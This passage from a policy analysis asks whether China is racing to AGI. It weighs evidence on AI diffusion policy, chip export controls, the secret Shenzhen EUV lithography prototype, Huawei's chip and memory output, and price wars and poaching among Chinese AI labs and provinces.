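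If AI works this way, most of the gains come from adoption. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 because it spread machine tools through almost every branch of industry, rather than because it dominated the most important inventions in electricity or chemicals. China has good reason to want a similar effect, since its total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis and by 0.7% a year in the decade after. Xi Jinping has spoken in similar terms, telling a 2018 summit that successive industrial revolutions had changed the course of human history.

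China's manufacturing sector is a huge potential customer for AI. The State Council cites the country's "complete industrial system", its data and its many potential uses for AI as advantages. Robot makers can buy motors, sensors and batteries from the companies that supply electric car and phone makers. Chan told Congress that the robot maker Unitree had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, writes in the DigiChina forum that robotaxis have reached more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six American cities where commercial services have permission to operate.

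The last step in the argument is the claim that being first brings little added benefit. If a follower can match a new model within months, the leader pays for the discovery but gains only a short lead. Followers may also save on safety work. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American alignment and security work. Price can also matter more to customers than a small difference in quality. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that American companies are uneasy about Chinese models but use them because they cost 5% as much. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the assumption that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage.

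This is the weakest step in the argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the opposing view. In this view, once AI can do most AI research, each better model speeds up the development of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A small lead at that point would grow instead of disappearing, and the leader might turn it into military superiority. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in the paper, considers it plausible that AI development could enter such a phase. Electricity would then be a poor comparison, because power stations don't do the research that improves them.

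It is also unclear whether Beijing believes that being first matters little. The 2017 AI plan called for building China's "first-mover advantage", and Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity". Chinese officials have openly endorsed the first three steps of the argument, but the fourth comes mainly from foreign analysts and, according to Chorzempa, from Chinese labs.

### Whether China is good at diffusion

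Much of the theory behind this account comes from Ding's work, but he doubts that China is good at spreading technology. In 2024 he found an "implementation gap" between the models Chinese labs could build and what Chinese businesses did with them. A 2020 report had found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had begun projects to improve their business with data-based predictions. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to digital technology, 67 places behind the United States, and a ministry estimated that the country was short of 5 million AI workers. Ding also thought that the Chinese government shared the West's fixation on breakthroughs, since its 2017 plan aimed to make China the leading centre of AI innovation.

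People who think Beijing wants diffusion can reply that governments often push hardest where their countries are weak. AI+ came nine months after Ding's essay and addresses several of the problems the essay describes, including training and links between universities and industry. This reply defends the claim that Beijing wants diffusion, but it gives no reason to think Beijing will achieve it. Schaefer cites newer figures from a state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Ding's figures for 2018 seem to use a different measure, so the two sets cannot show a trend, but in both the Chinese rate is less than half the American one.

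Some of the barriers to adoption are political. Ding found that large state-owned companies were reluctant to put their data in the cloud and that censorship rules were a poor fit for language models. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to open it to the public. In a ChinaTalk debate with a believer in a Chinese AGI race, a sceptic argues that this delay shows China is not racing to AGI. The delay counts equally against the idea that Beijing puts adoption first, because in this case it put political control ahead of getting a chatbot to the public.

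Arcesati suggests judging AI+ by productivity per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots in use. By that standard, it is too early to say whether the policy is working. Local governments short of cash have joined in eagerly, but many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

### Choice or a shortage of chips

The rival explanation is that China emphasises diffusion because it cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier. The American analysts who describe a distinct Chinese strategy partly concede this. Brookings calls the approach "partly driven by necessity", and Chan told Congress that export controls and a lack of capital had pushed Chinese labs towards efficient models.

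In the ChinaTalk debate, the believer claims that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get enough of them. The sceptic answers that China added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that they are "smeared like peanut butter on a bagel" across many small data centres. The sceptic concludes that China lacks belief in AGI more than it lacks chips, since an investor who thought AGI was close would have concentrated them in large clusters.

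Schaefer's account of China's data centres suggests another reason the chips are scattered. Local officials built the centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether there was demand or enough electricity, while state-owned companies and agencies preferred to keep their own machines. This could have happened whatever anyone in Beijing believed about AGI.

A few observations could help separate choice from constraint.

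| Evidence | If Beijing chose diffusion | If a chip shortage forced it | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the 2022 controls on AI chips | It favours applications | It favours the largest possible models | It favoured applications |
| Use of the chips China already has | Many users share them | A few labs get most of them | Many small data centres hold them |
| Response to an offer of better foreign chips | Beijing is in no hurry to buy | Beijing buys all it can | Beijing limited imports |
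| Use of Chinese chips once they are plentiful | Factories and services get most of them | Labs build giant training clusters | Chips are still scarce |

Internet Plus came seven years before Washington's controls on AI chips, so it seems Beijing chose to focus on using AI and wasn't forced to by the controls. But the controls began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Chinese leaders never had unrestricted access to chips after seeing ChatGPT.

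Beijing's response to the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, is better evidence. When the Trump administration allowed sales to China, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected AGI within a few years and badly wanted to reach it first would probably have taken the chips. But a government pursuing AGI more slowly might also restrict imports, to build up suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. Arcesati describes a mixed approach in which China allows some foreign chips for its most advanced tasks while Huawei and others catch up.

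A chip shortage can also change what people want. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, observes that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world. Americans more often imagine sudden progress in software. Each view suits the country's existing resources, since China has robotics suppliers and the United States has chips. If the shortage has shaped Chinese ideas about AGI, a larger supply of chips might change them.

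The evidence so far suggests that Beijing's focus on applications is mostly a choice, while the leading labs have mostly had to adapt. The government was promoting applications before the controls and turned down some of the chips on offer. But DeepSeek says it wants AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building it.

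### How different the American plan is

Chorzempa doubts that official plans reveal two opposite strategies. In the DigiChina forum, he compares China's Five-Year Plan with the White House's AI Action Plan and finds that both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. Both governments want to speed up AI's development and spread, and both favour open-source models. The American plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", while the Chinese plan uses military metaphors and refers to "fierce international competition". He thinks the two differ most on the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles, while Beijing wants to organise the supply of chips, computing power and data.

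The American government also promotes diffusion, yet American companies are racing to AGI with private money. Chinese companies could do the same under AI+, which weakens the argument that a diffusion plan means China isn't racing. Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement (RSI) more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, says that AGI is its goal, and other labs have discussed RSI on calls with investors.

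The narrower claim, that Beijing wants AI in use rather than a race to AGI, still holds because a government can promote applications while its companies pursue something more ambitious. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh's title, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, covers the whole country, and that broader claim is harder to defend now than in 2025.

### The believer, the sceptic and the secret programme

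The two sides of the ChinaTalk debate disagree about how much official attention to AI companies means. The believer points out that Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's success. The sceptic replies that hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. An earlier premier courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but that did not protect Alibaba when regulators later cracked down on technology companies. Liang's meeting with Li Qiang was reportedly about the government's 2025 work report. The sceptic jokes that AI+ means "AI + literally anything but AGI", because the final report promised the "extensive application" of large models, along with AI phones and computers.

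They also disagree about how committed Chinese companies are to AGI. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years, and the head of MiniMax has compared pursuing it to the Long March. The sceptic instead cites Baidu's Robin Li, who thinks today's AI is far from AGI, and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI, which has retreated from building foundation models.

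People who think China is running a Manhattan Project for AI can argue that public caution, such as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's, may be a pose, and this is their hardest argument to answer. American Affairs likewise sees no reason to take Chinese planning documents at face value. The AI+ plan's silence proves little about secret work, since a government wouldn't disclose a secret laboratory in instructions to provinces about farm machinery and elder care.

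Decisions that would hurt a secret programme are more informative. A government with a large hidden AGI project would have wanted the H200s and had a strong reason to gather its scattered chips before 2026. A small research group could easily exist despite both decisions, but secret training of frontier models would be much harder to reconcile with them.

ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially about the government. It added that the question is framed as if China were a single actor, when some founders dream of AGI and officials want practical results. It said its verdict could change if the government or major investors radically concentrated resources, or if the tone of public statements changed.

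Beijing's tone has begun to change. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The believer argued that people who fear AGI must think it possible, but leaders can take the danger seriously without wanting to build AGI. A concentration of chips, money and researchers would be much stronger evidence of a race than this warning.

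## The case that the crash programme is in chips

China seems to have concentrated people, money and secrecy on one technology, the machines that print advanced chips. Analysts who stress this can accept most of the sceptics' evidence about AGI, because Beijing may have left AI models to private companies and focused its crash programme on the hardware they all need.

### The Shenzhen laboratory

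Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Reuters' December 2025 investigation, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*. In early 2025, a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Until then only ASML had mastered the technology, and it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. At the time of the investigation, it could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip.

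Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Recruiters targeted recently retired, Chinese-born staff, who had sensitive knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints than current employees. One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and he had instructions to call them by those names. Nobody outside the compound was allowed to know what the engineers were building, or even that they were there.

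The project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon in Japan. A team of about 100 recent graduates disassembles and reassembles lithography parts while a camera films each desk. Anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus.

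Reuters reports that the government runs the project as part of a chip strategy led by Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart so they don't learn about each other's work, and many team members sleep on site during the week. The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

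The comparison with the Manhattan Project came from these anonymous sources. Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei responded to Reuters. Semafor's news summary, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), then added "AI" to the label. But the aim the sources had described was to make advanced chips entirely on Chinese machines and remove the United States from China's supply chains. Such chips would go into phones and weapons as well as AI data centres.

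Other reports support the outline of the story. According to Asia Times, Chinese media had already claimed in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen. They said that the Harbin Institute of Technology supplied the light source, an institute in Changchun supplied the optics, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) assembled the machine. The Global Times, a Party-aligned newspaper, mocked the Reuters investigation as a sign of Western anxiety but did not deny that the laboratory existed. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography. The claims about false names and the 2028 target still come only from Reuters' sources.

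### How an EUV machine works

To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the layer below. It does this dozens of times, with a different pattern for each layer. A simple rule gives the finest detail that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and gives features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it gives features of about 12 nanometres even with a smaller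 aperture of 0.33.

A factory without EUV can still print finer details by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. SMIC makes its most advanced chips this way. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of misalignment.

An EUV machine works in five steps:

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 every second.
2. A laser hits each droplet and turns it into a plasma at around 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light.
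3. A curved mirror collects the light, and more mirrors shape it into an even beam.
4. The beam bounces off a mask that carries the circuit pattern.
5. A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer, while motors move the mask and the wafer in exact step.

The machine needs a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, and still reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, about 2% of the light is left (0.7¹¹). The light source therefore has to be extremely powerful, and a small flaw in any mirror can spoil a pattern whose features are a dozen nanometres wide.

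ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, a German company that needs months to make one. Engineers can learn how a motor works by taking it apart, but a finished mirror does not show them how Zeiss polished, coated and measured it. Second-hand DUV machines are little help with the mirrors because they focus light mainly with lenses. Reuters found that the Changchun institute had brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start running, but that the optics still needed a lot of work. The Shenzhen team failed to match the size of ASML's most advanced machines, which are about as big as a school bus, and made its prototype many times larger to get more power.

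### From a prototype to commercial chips

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. In 2008 AMD and IBM made a working test chip with one layer printed by EUV. Commercial chips followed in 2019, after ASML had spent billions of euros on research. The working chips that China officially aims to make in 2028 would be closer to the 2008 test chip than to the commercial chips of 2019.

China has reason to expect to develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did. "China has the advantage that commercial EUV now exists," Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works for the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters. TechInsights' *Huawei announces 5nm* likewise argues that copying a known solution is much faster and cheaper than inventing it. But ASML could work with the best suppliers in Germany, Japan and the United States, while China has to replace those suppliers as well as ASML.

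Much work remains on the light source. Asia Times describes two Chinese teams working on it in parallel. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's light-source work, heads one team, which uses solid-state lasers instead of ASML's carbon dioxide lasers. In a laboratory experiment, his team turned 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5%. Ignoring other losses, a 600-watt source would need about 17.5 kilowatts of laser power at 3.42% and 11 kilowatts at 5.5%. The other team, in Harbin, adds an electrical discharge and reportedly reaches about 100 watts, while ASML's sources approach 600.

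In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a third EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90% Chinese components and expects mass production in three to five years. At 15 watts, a machine would need about 40 times as long for each exposure as at 600 watts. Koch's test for meaningful progress also includes reliability and low contamination, and a short demonstration can't establish either.

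Korean specialists suspect that the publicity has other purposes. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says that China may want to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects have to show results and that prototypes attract funding. Both motives are reasons to wait for chips made with the prototypes before judging China's progress, though neither means that the prototypes are fake.

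*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that there were still none in August 2026. Analysts at the bank UBS studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers and judged the programme to be about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before mass production. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that they expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade. The Shenzhen team could still meet its target, because the target is only a first working chip and the UBS forecast is about a machine that could replace ASML's. Patents are a poor guide to a secret project because its engineers might not file any.

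China is further along with immersion DUV. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026) reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun production after absorbing teams from SMEE and the start-up Yuliangsheng. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a September Financial Times report that named Yuliangsheng as the maker and gave a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026. The two reports may describe the same effort, since the companies share an address. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025.

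The Chinese DUV machine also depends on foreign optics. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. Huawei's investment arm has put money into a Chinese lens maker and a light-source maker to close these gaps.

### Money and official backing

The state was investing in chips long before the Shenzhen project. It invests mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund", which buys stakes in chip companies. The first fund, set up in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, the second, in 2019, about 204 billion, and the third, in 2024, 344 billion ($47.5 billion). Together they total 687 billion yuan, about 0.5% of China's 2024 GDP. A Chinese project that spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would use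 up that sum in about 15 months, while the funds have well over a decade to invest it.

*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, mentions an announced $43 billion investment in domestic EUV development. That is almost as much as the entire third fund, so the figure probably covers far more than EUV. No reliable budget for the Shenzhen project is public.

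Chip companies also have other sources of money. Shenzhen launched its own 10-year fund in October 2025, according to a MERICS timeline. Paul Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. Huawei spends about $25 billion a year on research and development, according to TechInsights, though only part of this goes into chips. Private investors are enthusiastic too. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that shares in the memory maker CXMT rose 470% on their first day of trading in Shanghai.

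Official language is much stronger on chips than on AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The plan was based on the Party's October 2025 recommendations, which put this phrase right after a call to improve the new whole-nation system. The government's 2026 work report also made semiconductors a "pillar industry", a designation that Trivium China expects to bring more subsidies, cheap credit and state purchases.

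The planners don't explain what the extraordinary measures are. Trivium China found a clue in Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School, where an article called for new "organizational methods" and "policy tools" and cited the American and European chips acts as examples of unconventional policy. By that standard, a subsidy law could count as an extraordinary measure. None of the documents published with the plan orders a huge new subsidy programme or the replacement of all foreign technology. Triolo notes that the planners set no single headline target for chip performance or capacity and treat chips as part of a wider system that includes software, data and cloud computing.

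More money may not help much, because earlier funding produced much waste. The CSIS analysis describes duplicated projects and a "rotten tail" of ventures that had political support but no technical future. The best-known failure is probably Wuhan Hongxin, which planned to invest 128 billion yuan and collapsed without making a commercial chip. In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of the Big Fund's general manager. A campaign to build hundreds of chip companies is more prone to such waste than a single laboratory trying to finish one machine, which may be why Beijing organised its EUV work more tightly.

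"Silicon to Sovereignty", a chapter of the USCC's annual report of 18 November 2026, examines the whole supply chain. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) reports that the commissioners think China has not yet broken through in processor manufacturing, memory, chipmaking equipment or software to replace Nvidia's CUDA. They describe the resulting gap in compute as considerable and blame it mainly on export controls.

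The commissioners also found that military buyers had repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025, for uses including nuclear simulation. If Chinese chips were nearly as good, the military would have little reason to rely on a hostile supplier.

### What the factories deliver now

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. The research group Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia's B300 and estimated what each company would produce during the year.

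| Measure | Huawei and its suppliers | Nvidia and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in low-precision arithmetic | 2,000 trillion operations a second (Ascend 950) | 13,500 trillion (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second (950DT version) | 8 terabytes a second (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million (SMIC's N+3 process) | 224 million (TSMC's N3P, for the new Rubin chip) |
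| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in 2026, counted in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

At the somewhat higher precision common in training, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's total output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The comparison overstates Huawei's position, because its less mature software tends to leave more of a chip's capacity unused. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth per dollar, and may match Nvidia if an Ascend costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. It also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

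Output has grown quickly. Huawei had earlier planned to make up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Each Ascend chip contains two processor dies, so 1.5 million finished chips would need about 3 million dies, nearly twice the plan.

SMIC makes most of the new processor dies, and its yield, the share of dies that work, is well below that of Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures for Nvidia. Large dies suffer most, because each has more room for a defect:

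share of good dies ≈ e^(−defects per area × die area)

Epoch AI thinks Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400 because smaller dies are more likely to work. At an illustrative defect rate of 0.2 per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

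Memory is the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC's advanced lines could handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if Huawei got all of them. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.

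Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT and others expand, but Chinese HBM is also two generations behind the best. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's compute output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A working EUV machine alone would not solve this problem, because a processor is of little use without memory to supply it with data.

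Huawei's plans don't depend on EUV arriving soon. The Ascend models due through late 2028 use DUV processes, and most of their extra speed has to come from putting more silicon in each package. After that, Huawei wants to stack layers of circuits. The head of its chip division, He Tingbo, says this will give the equivalent of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to TechCentral.ie's *Huawei touts new chipmaking technology to sidestep US restrictions*. TSMC expects to reach that level in 2028. Huawei coordinates the EUV project, so it presumably knows how the prototype is progressing, and it has still prepared for several more years without EUV.

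### Chips on the five-part test

The EUV project, unlike the rest of the chip industry, does much better on the test than anything China is known to be doing in AI models.

| Part of the test | EUV project | Chip industry as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| One defined goal | Met: working chips from the prototype by 2028 | Not met: many kinds of chips, tools and materials |
| One command | Probably met: the state runs it and Huawei coordinates | Partly met: central bodies, cities, funds and Huawei all back suppliers |
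| Public money on a national scale | Unknown | Partly met: very large, but spread over many years and companies |
| Pooled talent and materials | Mostly met: institutes, companies and ASML veterans work together | Partly met: some teams have merged, but chipmakers still compete |
| Secrecy | Met, although Huawei has confirmed that China is working on EUV | Not met: companies sell shares and advertise prototypes |

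The Manhattan Project pursued two bomb fuels at once under a single command, so the rival light-source teams could also be part of one centrally run programme. Stronger evidence of a single command would be someone's ability to drop the losing method, but public evidence doesn't show whether Ding's commission has done that or could.

Huawei's position is unusual for a crash programme. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was an Army officer, while Huawei is a company that will buy the machines, compete with other chip designers and invest in the suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Lin Qingyuan of the research firm Bernstein, who described Huawei's part in the DUV work as "a project management role" and said such an effort needs "a central orchestrating power". A company may do this job better than a ministry because it knows what a chip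 factory needs, but it may also favour suppliers that it partly owns.

The EUV project is closer in size to Los Alamos than to the whole Manhattan Project. Reuters' sources spoke of thousands of engineers across the country. The Manhattan Project employed far more people, most of whom built and ran the plants that produced bomb fuel. China has not yet reached the stage of needing factories full of EUV machines, so a programme on the full Manhattan scale could still follow.

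### Whether a crash programme suits chipmaking

Some critics would reject the comparison because a bomb has to work only once, at almost any price, while a lithography machine has to print thousands of wafers accurately, day after day, at a cost that customers will pay. JPMorgan's analysts made this point about the Chinese DUV machines, telling clients that a handful of tools is little evidence of "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability" in volume production. (Overlay is how accurately one layer lines up with the next.) ASML pushed aside Nikon and Canon, which also had working machines, and won the DUV market by steadily improving its own for two decades, as Sterling recalls in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

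By the time China has copied today's EUV machine, ASML will be selling a better one and TSMC will have years more experience with EUV. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in the DigiChina forum that advanced chipmaking has become an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed it up.

Part of this objection exaggerates the difference. The Manhattan Project was also largely a manufacturing effort, but it could ignore costs because the Army was the only customer. Export controls have put Chinese toolmakers in a similar position, because their customers may lose access to foreign machines. "For Chinese customers it may be this or nothing," Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center told Sterling. Officials have also begun requiring chipmakers to buy about half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. If Beijing only wanted enough advanced chips for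 its army and a few AI labs, it could accept machines that ASML's customers would reject.

But for now Chinese chipmakers can choose foreign machines. SMIC is testing the domestic DUV machines on simpler chips while it relies on ASML's for production, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under a wartime command, SMIC's managers would have had to install the Chinese machines and accept the losses.

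The label "crash programme" therefore fits the EUV prototype better than it fits the chip industry that would have to use the machine. A state can gather the right engineers in one building and give them a deadline, and this may well produce a working chip by 2028 or 2030. Producing millions of AI processors would then take years of small improvements by many companies, including memory makers. ASML and its customers needed 11 years to get from the 2008 test chip to commercial production. Even if China had a working chip in 2028 and then took half as long, its AI labs would wait until about 2034 for Chinese chips made with EUV.

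## The case that rival firms and provinces set the pace

The companies that build China's AI models undercut each other's prices and hire away each other's researchers, while provinces and cities pay to attract these companies. Nobody has found a counterpart to the Shenzhen chip laboratory among them. David Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has.

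In an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, Lin describes about 5,100 AI companies competing in a market that Beijing struggles to steer. The essay challenges a common view in Washington that the companies' progress must result from Beijing's planning, because Beijing has the legal power to make them obey. Chinese commentators call such competition "involution" (内卷, *neijuan*), meaning that everyone works harder and hardly anyone gains. Lin describes three forms of it: price wars, the poaching of researchers and rivalry between provinces. Beijing's policies have helped to cause all three, but Lin thinks Beijing cannot fully control any of them.

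### Price wars

In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model for business customers by 99%. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent announced their own cuts within days, and many mid-sized companies could not keep up.

DeepSeek started another round of price cuts in May 2026, when it made permanent a 75% cut to the price of its V4-Pro model. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) reports that cached input, which is text the system has already processed and can reuse, then cost 0.025 yuan (less than half a US cent) per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An industry insider told the newspaper that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity. In June, Tencent's cloud service halved its price for a model from MiniMax, and ByteDance released a cheaper video model.

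Lin wrote in early June that there was "no price floor in sight", but DeepSeek began to raise some prices within weeks. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that V4-Pro would cost $1.77 per million output tokens at busy times. Under the scheme DeepSeek announced in August, customers pay half as much outside the peak hours of 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). Since it charges more when demand is highest, DeepSeek is probably short of computing power rather than customers.

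Other labs stopped competing mainly on price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes price cuts of up to 99% over six months, but also labs that chose to compete on performance, at least one of which wanted to charge frontier prices for frontier ability. *中国AI闪电战* (2026), an August article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), lists Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the better models that labs sold at higher prices. They were still cheaper than their American rivals.

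Some of the price cuts would have happened without involution. Analysts quoted by the Global Times credit better technology as well as competition, and OpenAI made the largest price cut in its history in 2026. The Chinese government wants AI in every factory and office, and cheap models serve that goal, so low prices alone don't show that Beijing has lost control. Low prices may do more damage to the labs' own ambitions, because a lab with thin margins has less to spend on research and must raise more from investors.

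### Poaching

Lin points out that China's leading AI companies are all within a two-hour flight of each other, which makes it easy for researchers to change employers. ByteDance and Tencent have offered millions to attract people from rivals. Alibaba's AI lab has been a target, and the reported departure of a DeepSeek researcher coincided with another round of offers.

Lin accepts that a competitive job market isn't bad in itself, but objects when companies poach researchers from each other instead of training new ones. This may be too harsh, because a researcher who moves to another lab also brings knowledge of which experiments failed, and labs rarely publish that. Poaching could therefore help Chinese AI as a whole even while it hurts the lab that loses the researcher.

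The bidding for researchers by ByteDance and Tencent is also good evidence against a crash programme in AI models. The Manhattan Project brought leading physicists together at Los Alamos to work towards a shared goal. If the Chinese state were assigning researchers to a joint AGI effort, these firms would not be free to bid for them.

### Provinces with their own champions

Chinese provincial and city leaders win promotion partly by producing visible results in industries that the central government considers strategic. They have only a few years in each post, so they tend to copy whatever seems to be working elsewhere. American Affairs gives the example of computing vouchers, which the central planning commission began to encourage in December 2023. Under these schemes, a city usually pays 30% to 60% of an AI company's bill for renting computing power. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou,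 Chengdu and other cities now offer them. Standard vouchers are worth about $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million.

Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, also pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. The city would be unlikely to set its rewards this way if AGI were its top priority.

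Provinces and cities sometimes invest in companies from elsewhere. Zhipu is based in Beijing, but in March 2025 it raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, which are in three different provinces. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments funding AI companies, which is nearly every one in the country.

*Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, a 2024 study by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, has the best data on what provincial governments want. It compares the central government's 2017 AI plan with the provincial plans that cited it.

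| | Central plan of 2017 | Provincial plans combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of international competition or competitiveness | 14 | 11 |
| Mentions of national security | 8 | 4 |
| Mentions of defence | 11 | 14 |
| Target for the core AI industry in 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 432 billion yuan |
| Target for the core AI industry in 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 704 billion yuan |

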